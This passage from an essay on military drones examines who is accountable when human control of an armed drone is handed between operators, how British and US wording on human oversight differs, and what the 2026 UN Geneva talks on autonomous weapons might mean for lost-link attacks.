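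This reply is more convincing for careless handovers than for careful ones, because command responsibility applies to crimes and most bad handovers would be honest mistakes. If the pilot, the battle manager and the engineers all took reasonable care and civilians still died, there may be no crime for a commander to answer for. The same can happen with an ordinary bomb, but shared control may make it more common because each person has only part of the information.

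The doctrine also applies only to a commander's own forces. If an American pilot approved the target and an Australian battle manager had control when the drone fired, each country's commanders could blame the other country's officer.

Logs record what was on a screen, which may differ from what the person looking at it understood. Logs stored on the drone may be destroyed with it, so the controllers' stations need their own copies. Logs also make it easy to blame whoever touched the controls last. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the pilot, although the design of the console contributed a lot to the accident. In the example above, the battle manager had 25 seconds between taking control and the shot, and whoever designed a handover that allowed so little time should share the blame.

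### Britain's policy and the talks in Geneva

Britain describes the human role differently. A 2024 British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The website also quotes wider British doctrine, which calls for "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. The Pentagon avoids the word "control" in the directive and deleted several references to it in 2023. An official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

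The difference could matter when a link fails before the drone fires. A British lawyer might argue that the drone is no longer under human control, while an American could point to the judgment the pilot exercised in approving the target. But strict limits of time and area are arguably a form of control too, and the British wording about context allows that reading. The two countries could therefore have the same rule for the same drone. The general phrases don't settle the matter, so a joint squadron would have to compare the detailed rules of engagement.

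International rules may eventually narrow these differences. On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to work on rules for weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. They aim to develop the rules within two years, and Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Most states wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept one (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The countries made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

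The rules may not affect a CCA whose targets a person always selects, except perhaps after a lost link. If the link failed after someone approved the attack on the launcher, the CCA could finish the attack under a rule that required human control only at approval, but not under one that required control until weapon release. The United States would probably resist the second rule, because an enemy could then stop any approved attack by jamming the link. Countries might more easily agree that an incoming controller must confirm any approval the previous one gave, which would usually take only a few seconds.
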